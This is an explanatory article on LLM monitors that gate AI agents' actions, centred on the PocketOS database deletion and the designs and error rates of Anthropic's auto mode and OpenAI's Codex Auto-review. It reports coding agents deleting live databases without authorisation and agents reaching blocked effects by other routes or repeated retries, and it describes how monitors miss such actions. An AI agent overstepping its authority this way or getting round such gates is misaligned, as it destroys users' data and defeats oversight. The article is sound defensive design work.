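# Turning a language model monitor's judgment into a binding enforcement decision

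## What makes a monitor's verdict binding?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to run commands, change files and send messages. Nobody can read everything that a busy agent does, or everything that millions of people do on a large platform, so some operators use a second language model, called a monitor. The monitor compares an action or a user's conduct with a written policy and returns a verdict. The verdict is binding when ordinary program code acts on it without waiting for a person, for example by withholding a command, ending a session or suspending an account. Operators can reverse some of these consequences but not others, and some of the actions that the monitor wrongly allows are also irreversible.

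### A deletion that took nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Leib (2026) reported the founder's account for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The volume held both the live data and its backups, and a single call deleted them in about nine seconds.

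The agent was Cursor, made by the US company Anysphere according to Information Age, and it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that it found the digital key for the call in an unrelated file. Railway's own write-up of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the key, which was valid, gave access to the customer's whole account and that Railway's programming interface (API) treated the request like any other. Access control worked as intended by establishing that the key belonged to a customer, but no further check confirmed that the customer wanted the database deleted.

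Safety rules given to an agent as instructions work only as long as the agent follows them. PocketOS had written such rules into its agent's configuration, and they did not help. Fortune (2025) reported a similar failure in July 2025, when an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, although its user had told it not to proceed without human approval.

### The same request with a monitor in the way

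Suppose PocketOS had put a monitor between the agent and Railway. When the agent issues the call that would delete the volume, an enforcement gate, which is ordinary code, intercepts the call and holds it. The gate sends the monitor the proposed call, the user's task and the policy, which might forbid deleting live data unless the user has asked for it. The monitor finds a routine task in staging, a destructive call, and no evidence that the volume belongs to staging alone. It returns the verdict "block" with a score of 0.9, which should reflect how likely a violation is. The gate acts if the score reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the gate discards the call and returns a refusal to the agent, which must then try another approach or ask its user.

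*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) uses existing security engineering terms for these roles. The policy decision point is the service that evaluates a call and returns "allow", "deny" or "require approval", and the enforcement point is the part of the system that requests the decision and acts on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places the enforcement point on the action instead of on access to data. This check, which PocketOS lacked, can stop an agent even when its access is lawful.

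The monitor can make two kinds of error. Letting the deletion through is a miss. Blocking a harmless call, such as the removal of an empty test volume that the user had asked for, is a false alarm. In a hypothetical month, the gate submits 10,000 calls, 20 of which would do real damage. The base rate, the share of all judged cases that are harmful, is 0.2%. If the monitor lets 3 of the 20 through, its miss rate is 15%. If it also flags 50 of the 9,980 harmless calls, its false-alarm rate is about 0.5%. The gate then blocks 67 calls, only 17 of which are harmful. Because harmful calls are so rare, about three in four blocks stop harmless work, even though the monitor flags only about one harmless call in 200.

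### Advice, binding verdicts and overrides

None of this determines who acts on the verdict, which *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) treats as a separate design choice. The paper divides automation into gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and each of the four can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. PocketOS could have automated the whole judgement and still left its founder, Jeremy Crane, to act on the verdict.

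In that arrangement the verdict is advice, which a person reads before deciding what to do. The same holds for a monitor that observes every call and only writes warnings to a log, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would class as mediation (observing and evaluating) without enforcement (blocking, modifying or rolling back). Advice has the advantage of leaving the final decision to a human, but it depends on that person paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, and the prompts carried no warning from a monitor, so the number does not prove that people would approve a flagged deletion. It does suggest that confirming quickly becomes a habit. Advice also has to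 arrive in time, and nine seconds is not enough if the command does not wait for the reader.

A binding verdict takes effect without anyone having to read it and act on it. Anthropic's auto mode works this way, and so does the OpenAI system described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). But the verdict binds only if the gate that enforces it covers every route by which the action could reach the world. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), a design for a monitor at the edge of an agent's sandbox, states this requirement as three guarantees: every effect that leaves the sandbox passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and no effect that the monitor refuses becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold if there are no unmonitored channels and both the host and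 the monitor work correctly, but they don't ensure that the monitor releases the right things.

The PocketOS agent shows why the first guarantee is hard to meet. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent bypassed the dashboard and sent its request to an older API endpoint that lacked the delay. A gate around the agent's official list of tools could fail similarly, because a script that the agent writes and runs may reach the same endpoint without appearing on the list.

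A binding verdict with an override is a middle option between advice and a purely automatic verdict. The code acts on the verdict at once, but a named person may reverse it. The override is more useful when the gate wrongly blocks an action than when it wrongly allows one. Crane can release a wrongly blocked deletion an hour later and lose only that hour, but he can't use the override to stop a deletion that has already happened. The agent must also be unable to operate the override itself. After the incident, Crane demanded "confirmation that cannot be auto-completed by an agent", such as a text message to a person.

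Operators can also be mistaken about whether a monitor's verdicts are advisory or binding. The OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) records that a bug in Discord's moderation system led to bans on more than 8,000 accounts between May and July 2026. The system, which judged images, had flagged spreadsheets and chessboards as harmful content, and the bug let those flags lead to bans without human review. If a reviewer had read the flags first, these errors would have been only a nuisance.

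### Which of the two errors is final

When the monitor's verdict on a database command is uncertain, the gate should hold the command. Missing a destructive command destroys the data, whereas a false alarm only makes the agent retry or takes a minute of the user's time.

When a monitor's verdict would lead to a sanction against a person, doubt is a reason to wait. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta flagged their accounts for deletion on grounds of fraud and deception, wrongly according to the article. Hanson appealed. A week later Meta denied the appeal, told her it would permanently delete all her information, and added, "You cannot request another review of this decision." If Meta had waited and the accounts had belonged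 to a real fraudster, more people might have been cheated in the meantime, but Meta could still have closed the accounts afterwards. Once it has erased a business's accounts on a false alarm, it cannot restore them.

A report to the police is harder still to take back, because someone else makes the next decision. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Anthropic's chatbot Claude about violent ideas. A company that regretted such a report could tell the prosecutor, but it could not drop the charge itself.

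Whether doubt should count for or against enforcement therefore depends on the action the verdict triggers. A monitor may give the same score, 0.7, to a deletion command and a user's message. That score may be more than enough to justify holding the command but far too low to justify erasing the user's account. An operator who uses one verdict to trigger several consequences needs a separate rule for each, and how much the rules should differ depends on the harm each error would cause.

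Holding an action when in doubt is safe only if nothing irreversible happens during the hold. In some cases, both acting and waiting can have irreversible consequences. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that Meta was right to disable an account permanently over severe threats of violence against a journalist, but raised due-process concerns about how the company disables accounts in general. Delaying such a ban can leave the target of the threats in danger. Similarly, if an agent asks to shut down a server that is leaking customer records, holding the command lets the leak continue, and that exposure can't be undone.

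### Turning a final step into a reversible one

Where possible, it is better to change the action so that neither error is final. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring the prior state exactly: a full record of that state exists, the party that acted can write it back alone, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS got its data back, but the case still fails two of these conditions. Railway kept off-site disaster backups, so a record existed, but Crane could not restore it himself. Only Railway could, and it did so within 30 minutes of Crane reaching its chief executive, at the end of what he described as 30 hours of chaos. In the meantime, some rental firms could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars, and restoring the database later did not undo the disruption to those customers.

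Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes along these lines, each with a suggested policy for agents. The examples come from their registry of real tools.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | The three conditions above | Saving a version of code in Git | Act, then notify |
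| R2, compensable | A known further step at a bounded cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices | Changing database rows with no saved copy | Never act autonomously |

The labels are drafts, and people will dispute them. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, 75 of the resulting labels matched the registry and 67 were higher, meaning less reversible. Reversibility depends heavily on circumstances that can't be inferred from the tool's name. In the authors' browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored a draft in a rich-text editor.

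An operator can move an action up this table in several ways, the simplest of which is to delay the decision. The monitor in *Kairos* can gather evidence after the agent proposes an effect, as long as it decides before the effect becomes irreversible. When the agent writes a file whose purpose is unclear, the system applies the change to a copy that only the agent sees, and the agent keeps working. If the file later proves malicious, the monitor discards the copy. This quarantine works well for files, but a message to an outside party can't be undone once sent, so the system can only hold it at the boundary and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply to continue, holding the message fails too, and the monitor has to decide immediately.

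Soft deletion builds the delay into the action. In the workflow that Abdelwahab describes, a request to delete a volume schedules the deletion for a later time, and until then the data stays in place and the customer can cancel. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour recovery window to deletions through the API. Railway had already known that the window didn't cover them. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, and in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent and that the recovery window covered only the dashboard.

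The new window also has a limit. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had accidentally run a delete command inside a database asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply was that the two scenarios were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume from outside. To the host, a command inside the database is ordinary use, so a gate that treats deletion as reversible must distinguish between the two kinds. Any such window also helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes.

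For changes that no soft deletion covers, the system can take a snapshot first. *Parallax* (2026) proposes this for every file overwrite, deletion and database write, but concedes that snapshots don't help with sent emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services, for which it would require human approval. Restoring a snapshot can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it afterwards, and then restored the snapshot. The second writer's work was lost every time. Merging the versions saved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they touched the same line, the procedure stopped and left the conflict unresolved. A gate that offers rollback should therefore check for later changes before undoing an action.

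Sanctions can also be applied in stages. A platform can hide a post, then limit the account, then suspend it, and erase the data only after a long period in which a person has reviewed the case. Discord could restore its users because it still had their accounts, although some may have waited weeks, since the AI Incident Database (2026) dates the start of the problem to May. A credible threat against a journalist calls for immediate suspension without prior warnings, but the platform can still keep the account's contents, because erasing them would not make the journalist any safer. A report to the police has no such intermediate stages. The operator can have a person review the report before sending it, but cannot control what happens afterward.

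## How do systems in use act on a model's verdict?

Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, now have the kind of gate that PocketOS lacked, called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. Both companies have published how their gates work and their error rates.

### How auto mode sorts an agent's calls

Most calls never reach auto mode's monitor. Anthropic's March 2026 description of the design divides calls into three tiers. One covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read files or search text, and commands the user has approved in advance. Another covers edits to files inside the project folder, which the gate allows because the user can inspect them later through version control. Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere on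 the machine.

The advance approvals could have made the monitor pointless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had a standing permission for shell commands by June 2026, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything. For example, permission to run any Python script in effect lets the agent do whatever a script can do. Auto mode therefore suspends broad permissions while it is on and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

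The monitor checks the remaining calls in two stages. A quick filter, instructed to "err on the side of blocking", produces a single token (a word or word-piece), "yes" to block or "no" to allow. If the answer is "no", the call runs. If it is "yes", the model reads the same material again with a final instruction to reason carefully before answering, and this second answer determines whether the call runs. The model reasons only about the calls that the filter flags, and the system can reuse most of the earlier computation because only the final instruction changes.

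The monitor judges each call by its likely effect rather than its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor is supposed to judge what the script does. It compares the action with more than twenty default block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and finally checks whether the user authorised it.

Anthropic's monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because it might lead the monitor to a bad verdict, for instance if the agent claims that the user implicitly agreed. It removes tool output because that could contain hostile text from a file or web page. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that also saw the prose and tool output caught fewer overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. A monitor that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest, but it also blocked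 things that users had plainly requested. But if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the version Anthropic chose can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps by having ordinary code collect the missing facts. For example, before a command that would discard any unsaved work in a project can run, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the monitor.

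### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic measured the quick filter alone and then both stages together.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

This pattern arises because the reasoning stage receives only flagged calls, so it can release a call but cannot catch one that the filter let through. Each release either corrects a false alarm or creates a miss. The table implies that the reasoning stage releases about 95% of the harmless calls that the filter flags, about 11% of the flagged overeager actions and about 4% of the flagged leaks.

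If 10 calls in 10,000 are overeager, adding the reasoning stage prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more overeager action. That is a good trade if the extra action overwrites a scratch file, but a terrible one if it deletes a live database. For irreversible actions, an operator could skip the reasoning stage and act on the filter's verdict alone. The 17% figure is rough because it is based on only 52 cases.

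### Consent that doesn't cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites a project's shared history), but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user wrote "Clean up the PR", referring to a proposed code change, and the monitor treated this as permission for a force-push that the user had not mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the monitor extended that approval to the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

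These errors come from misjudging what the user meant, so a monitor that knew more about shell commands would still make them. Anthropic's later rules narrow what counts as permission. In its configuration guide, Anthropic distinguishes hard denials, which apply whatever the user says, from soft denials, which an exception or an explicit instruction can lift. A request to "clean up the repo" does not lift the block on a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. The user must name the detail that makes the action dangerous, and the permission normally covers only one action.

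The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The monitor therefore can't allow such a leak by interpreting the user's consent too broadly, but it still has to recognise the leak.

This account of the misses comes from a test set of 52 actions, which were included because an employee had denied them or someone had flagged them afterwards, so their danger was visible enough to notice. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests harm that is harder to see. In one task, the user asks for a database migration and the agent runs the project's own migration command, which also deletes three tables. Neither the request nor the command mentions the deletion, and auto mode let the command run.

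Of 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, 62.7% ended in damage under auto mode, compared with 71.6% without a monitor. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the monitor in auto mode's design and a Chinese model as the agent, so the results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product. As a remedy, they tested their own system, Caper, which takes a snapshot, runs each command in an isolated container, shows the monitor what changed, and restores the snapshot if the verdict is "block". When Caper replaced auto mode's monitor, with the same models, the share of tasks ending in damage fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Restoring a snapshot can't undo effects outside the container, so the method depends on cutting the container off from the network.

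### What the agent gets back after a denial

The gate returns a denial to the agent as the result of the call, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. The session normally continues, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry.

Over the year, Anthropic has changed how much information the agent receives about a denial. The March design returned the monitor's reason. By September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, most sessions returned only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". The late November version names the rule that the action matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". The name doesn't fully explain the denial, but the user can look up the rule and decide whether to add an exception or state the instruction more precisely.

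After 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The limit matters because each new attempt is another chance for the monitor to err. If it missed each attempt independently with a probability of 17%, an agent that tried three times would get at least one past it 43% of the time, and one that tried twenty times would almost certainly succeed. The true numbers are probably lower, because real attempts resemble one another and the monitor will often repeat its verdict. The limit rarely interrupts a well-behaved agent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 checked calls on average.

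The limit has become weaker for agents that work unattended. In March, reaching it ended the process, since there was nobody to ask. Now, according to Anthropic's November documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This helps when the monitor is wrong, but it also lets a persistent agent keep trying.

### Changes to auto mode since August

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026 and has since done so for every plan. The monitor originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default.

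The company has also taken one decision away from the monitor. In September, the monitor still judged commands to delete critical folders, such as the user's home folder or the root of the file system. By late November, ordinary code recognised these commands and, in the terminal, showed the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, the gate refuses the deletion. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message. The code recognises only two standard deletion commands and can miss some ways of writing them. It would not have caught the PocketOS deletion, which was an API request.

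In many sessions Anthropic's servers now carry out the check, and Claude Code fails closed, denying the action if they return no valid verdict. After ten responses in a row without one, auto mode ends the agent's turn, according to Anthropic's error reference. Sometimes a separate safety filter refuses the monitor's own request because of earlier text in the conversation. Claude Code then tells the agent that the denial is not a judgement on the action, and it leaves the denial out of the count towards 3 or 20, which keeps a technical fault from looking like evidence of a dangerous agent.

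### Apollo's retest and an independent stress test

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for weaknesses. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the monitor more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the monitor again on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic.

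On these held-out attacks, the revised monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but let through about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out result is stronger evidence because the combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the monitor. Anthropic doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the revised monitor, so some of the gain could come from blocking more calls of every kind, although the added information is a plausible reason for a real improvement. Anthropic also warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find the monitor's weak points.

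An earlier independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced far worse results. It gave Claude Code 128 system administration requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, or the possible extent of the damage, was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones, partly because the gate allows edits inside the project folder without a verdict, and these made up 36.8% of all the actions. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents achieved the same effect by editing the underlying files.

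The monitor also made many errors on the 160 actions that did reach it, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. A stricter monitor would have missed fewer but blocked even more harmless work. Error rates this high on both sides show that the monitor had trouble telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, as one might expect when the request leaves unclear what is permitted. Ji and colleagues don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because they chose a much harder workload. They also ran the test in April, before Apollo's work and the later rules.

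### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's gate begins with a sandbox, a set of technical limits on what the agent's commands can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in designated folders and run local commands, but it has no network access. Actions within these limits run without review. The agent must request approval for anything beyond them, such as contacting a website or writing to another folder. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product, describes a feature in which a second Codex agent reviews requests that would otherwise go to the user, while the sandbox stays the same.

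This second agent, the monitor, reads a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their output, and the exact request. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It may also make read-only lookups, though it rarely does. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that the monitor must answer in a strict machine-readable format and that the gate blocks the action if the answer is malformed or late. After a late answer, Codex sends the agent a message saying that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

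OpenAI's monitor may approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it (OpenAI, 2026, *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*). This discretion means it can misread the user's permission, as Anthropic's monitor does.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. These counts measure convenience, but they don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

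The team used synthetic cases to estimate misses because its real traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Recall, the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, was 90.3% for overeager actions and 99.3% for prompt injection, in which planted text steers the agent towards someone else's goal. The prompt injection result covers only running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When the team added other categories, including destructive deletion and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. The team says the monitor allowed the missed cases mostly because it judged them not serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. The lower figure is still more relevant to an operator worried about irreversible actions, because it includes destructive deletion.

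When the monitor denies a request, Codex gives the agent the monitor's rationale, forbids workarounds, and tells the agent to either take a materially safer route or stop and ask. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Any other outcome resets the count of consecutive denials, so the limit of 10 in 50 is meant to catch an agent that mixes blocked requests with acceptable ones.

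A user who disagrees with a denial can open a list of up to ten recent denials and approve one for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action in the same context. The monitor also reviews the retry, with the approval as part of the evidence, and may still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users waive the rule.

### Where the two designs differ

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
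| What the monitor judges | Shell commands, web requests and outside services | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| What runs without a verdict | Most reads, edits in the project, narrowly pre-approved commands | Whatever the sandbox permits, including local commands |
| What the monitor reads | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions | User's messages, tool calls and output, agent's visible updates |
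| How it reaches a verdict | Quick filter, then reasoning about flagged calls | One review, with optional read-only checks |
| Denial limit | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| After the limit | Claude Code asks the user, or an unattended agent continues | The turn ends |
| User's override | Specific permission, except for hard denials | One retry of one exact action, after another review |

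Either monitor would probably have reviewed the PocketOS deletion. It was a network request, which Codex's default sandbox blocks until someone approves it, and auto mode sends such commands to its monitor. Codex's monitor could have read tool output showing where the agent found the key, but auto mode's monitor would have seen only what the user asked for and what the agent was about to run. That might have been enough to stop the deletion, because one of auto mode's default rules blocks deleting a stored resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name.

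The designs differ more when the damage stays on the user's own machine. If the agent tries to run a command that would delete unsaved work in the project folder, auto mode sends the command to its monitor, whereas Codex can run it inside the sandbox without a review. An operator who chooses Codex's design should therefore keep anything irreplaceable outside the folders that the agent may change. Auto mode reviews more local actions, but this requires many more verdicts, any of which could be wrong.

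### Why the error rates don't form a ranking

OpenAI's miss rate of 9.7%, compared with Anthropic's 17% for overeager actions, doesn't establish that OpenAI's monitor is better, because Anthropic collected its cases from real sessions and OpenAI used synthetic ones. Ji and colleagues measured a miss rate of 81.0% for auto mode, against Anthropic's own 17%, which shows how strongly the choice of cases affects the result.

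OpenAI's and Anthropic's false-alarm rates have different denominators. OpenAI's monitor approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. Its denials make up 0.07% of all the agent's actions. Anthropic's 0.4% refers to a sample of tool calls, and the company doesn't state how many of them would have run without a verdict. Users approve some requests that they should refuse, so a few of OpenAI's apparent false alarms may have been correct denials.

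OpenAI also reports a recall of 96.1% on a test called MonitoringBench, counting a whole sequence of actions as caught if the monitor would reject any one of them. This gives the monitor several chances to catch each sequence, but in real use a rejection that comes after the damage is too late.

The published numbers are also out of date. Anthropic has changed its monitor's model and rules since March, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August. A fair comparison would run the current versions on the same tasks, which is difficult because the gates cover different actions. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tasks would never have reached its monitor, and changing the sandbox so that they did would have meant testing a different product. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, did run both products on the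 same injection attacks, but it measured how often attacks succeeded against each agent and its gate together.

Neither company presents its gate as a guarantee. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every prompt carefully. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though auto mode had blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers had. OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead its monitor into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that the gate does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

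Anthropic recommends fixed deny rules for actions that must never run. Ordinary code applies these rules before the monitor runs, and no verdict can override them. OpenAI likewise uses a network policy to block its own Codex agents from listed sites.

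## What should the monitor be made to return?

Auto mode's quick filter answers with a single token, and Codex's monitor fills in a short form. Ordinary code has to act on either answer without interpreting it. If a monitor wrote "This looks risky, although the user may have meant it", the code could not determine whether to run the call. Operators therefore ask for structured output, which has fixed fields and permitted values, and they can enforce this format through constrained decoding.

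### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the decoder, the program that runs the model, picks one. In constrained decoding, the decoder first checks the vocabulary against a schema, which lists the fields and their permitted values. It gives probability zero to any token that would make a valid answer impossible, then rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the model gave a permitted token t the probability p(t), its new probability is p(t) divided by the sum of p(u) over all permitted tokens u.

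Suppose the schema permits only "allow", "block" and "undecided" in the verdict field, each a single token. When the model reaches that field, it gives "block" a probability of 0.18, "allow" 0.12 and "undecided" 0.02. The remaining 0.68 is spread over other words, such as "probably". The decoder removes those words and divides the three permitted values by 0.32, which gives 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. The gate receives a usable verdict, but no indication that the model had put about two thirds of its probability on words the schema doesn't permit.

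Constrained decoding can also change the verdict. Say 60% of a model's unconstrained answers begin with "block" and 40% with "allow", but five in six of the "block" answers add a condition, such as "unless the volume is empty". That leaves 10% of all answers as a plain "block" and 40% as a plain "allow". A program that discarded every invalid answer and tried again would return "allow" 80% of the time. Constrained decoding picks the first word before it rules out the condition, so it returns "block" 60% of the time. In this example it favours blocking, but it could just as easily favour allowing in another. Giving the model a field for such conditions before the verdict helps.

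Asking for a format in the prompt is a weaker method than constraining the output. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents a safety model that reasons about a text using a written policy. The software appends a short instruction to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", but the reply can still end differently. OpenAI combined the two methods in the first version of Codex's monitor, a March 2026 code change called *Add guardian approval MVP*. The prompt described the format, and the software supplied a schema to constrain the final message. The gate still denied the action if the answer was malformed, which was sensible because an answer can break off before it is complete.

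A verdict can fit the schema and still be wrong. Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, reports that a new prompt for Codex's monitor, released on 9 July 2026, caused the monitor to flag ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft, and scripts that routinely replace passwords and keys as attempts to steal them. OpenAI restored the earlier policy and request format four days later. No schema could have caught these errors, because a denial is always one of the permitted answers.

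### A form for the database call

For the PocketOS deletion, a monitor could fill in the following form from top to bottom.

| Field | Permitted values | Answer for the PocketOS call |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | An identifier from the policy, or "none" | D2, deleting stored data |
| Evidence | Exact quotations, each with its source | The line of the call that deletes the volume |
| Severity | Low, medium, high, critical | Critical |
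| Authorisation | Explicit, implied, none | None |
| Verdict | Allow, block, undecided | Block |
| Reason if undecided | Missing fact, unclear rule, not applicable | Not applicable |

The rule field names the rule that governs this kind of call, whether or not the call breaks it. If the field named only broken rules, filling it in would commit the monitor to a verdict in the first line. The schema can restrict the field to a list of existing rule identifiers, which stops the monitor from inventing a rule. When the operator adds a rule to the policy, its identifier has to be added to the list.

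Code can check the evidence field. The gate can search the material the monitor received for each quotation and reject the answer if the words aren't there. A match shows that the quotation is genuine, but it may still be irrelevant.

Severity needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. One option is to define it by what recovery would take, as Waghmare and Sufi do for their classes. Low would then mean that nothing is lost, medium that the user can restore what was lost alone, high that recovery needs outside help, and critical that recovery is impossible.

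Authorisation has its own field because most of the misses Anthropic examined came from wrongly assumed consent. A value of "explicit" should require a quotation from one of the user's messages, so that code can check whether that message names the volume. The check will reject some real permissions, such as when the user wrote "the old test volume" instead of its name, but the gate can resolve those by prompting the user to confirm.

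A monitor that can't decide must return the reason, because the remedy depends on it. Code may be able to look up a missing fact, such as whether the volume holds live data, whereas an unclear rule needs attention from whoever wrote the policy. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a schema for content moderation.

The form leaves out anything the gate already has, such as the call's number and its exact text. A monitor could copy these wrongly, and the gate might then apply the verdict to the wrong call. Codex's review messages likewise keep the judgement and the action in separate parts, according to *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026).

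### How code turns the form into an action

The monitor's work ends with the form. Ordinary code then goes down a fixed table and applies the first row that fits.

| What the gate finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule forbids the call | Refuses, whatever the monitor would answer |
| No valid form, or a quotation it can't find | Holds the call |
| "Block" | Refuses and names the rule |
| "Undecided" | Holds the call and looks up the fact or asks a person |
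| "Allow", critical severity | Holds the call until a person confirms it |
| "Allow", high severity, authorisation implied or absent | Holds the call and asks the user |
| "Allow", high severity, explicit authorisation | Takes a snapshot, then runs the call |
| "Allow", low or medium severity | Runs the call |

The table lets the gate be stricter than the verdict but never more lenient. If the monitor rated the PocketOS deletion critical but answered "allow", the gate would still hold it. An operator can test how the code handles all 36 combinations of severity, authorisation and verdict before switching it on, which is more thorough than any test of a prompt can be.

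The table does not help when the monitor's answers are wrong but consistent with each other. A monitor that mistook the live volume for an empty test volume would answer "low" and "allow", and the gate would run the call. The same would happen with the hidden harms that Wu and colleagues tested, because asking for more fields doesn't give the monitor facts it lacks.

An operator who suspends accounts needs a different table. If code can't find a passage the monitor quoted, a deletion command should be held, and so should a suspension, which means the account stays open. A high severity rating without good evidence should send the case to a person instead of triggering the suspension.

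The first row of the table matters most for irreversible actions, because it doesn't depend on the monitor. OpenAI uses rules that match the opening words of a command and can allow it, block it or require approval. If several rules match, the strictest one applies, according to Vaughan. The rules let any command they don't match through to the monitor. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, offers the opposite default. Code checks each tool call against written policies and denies any call that no policy permits.

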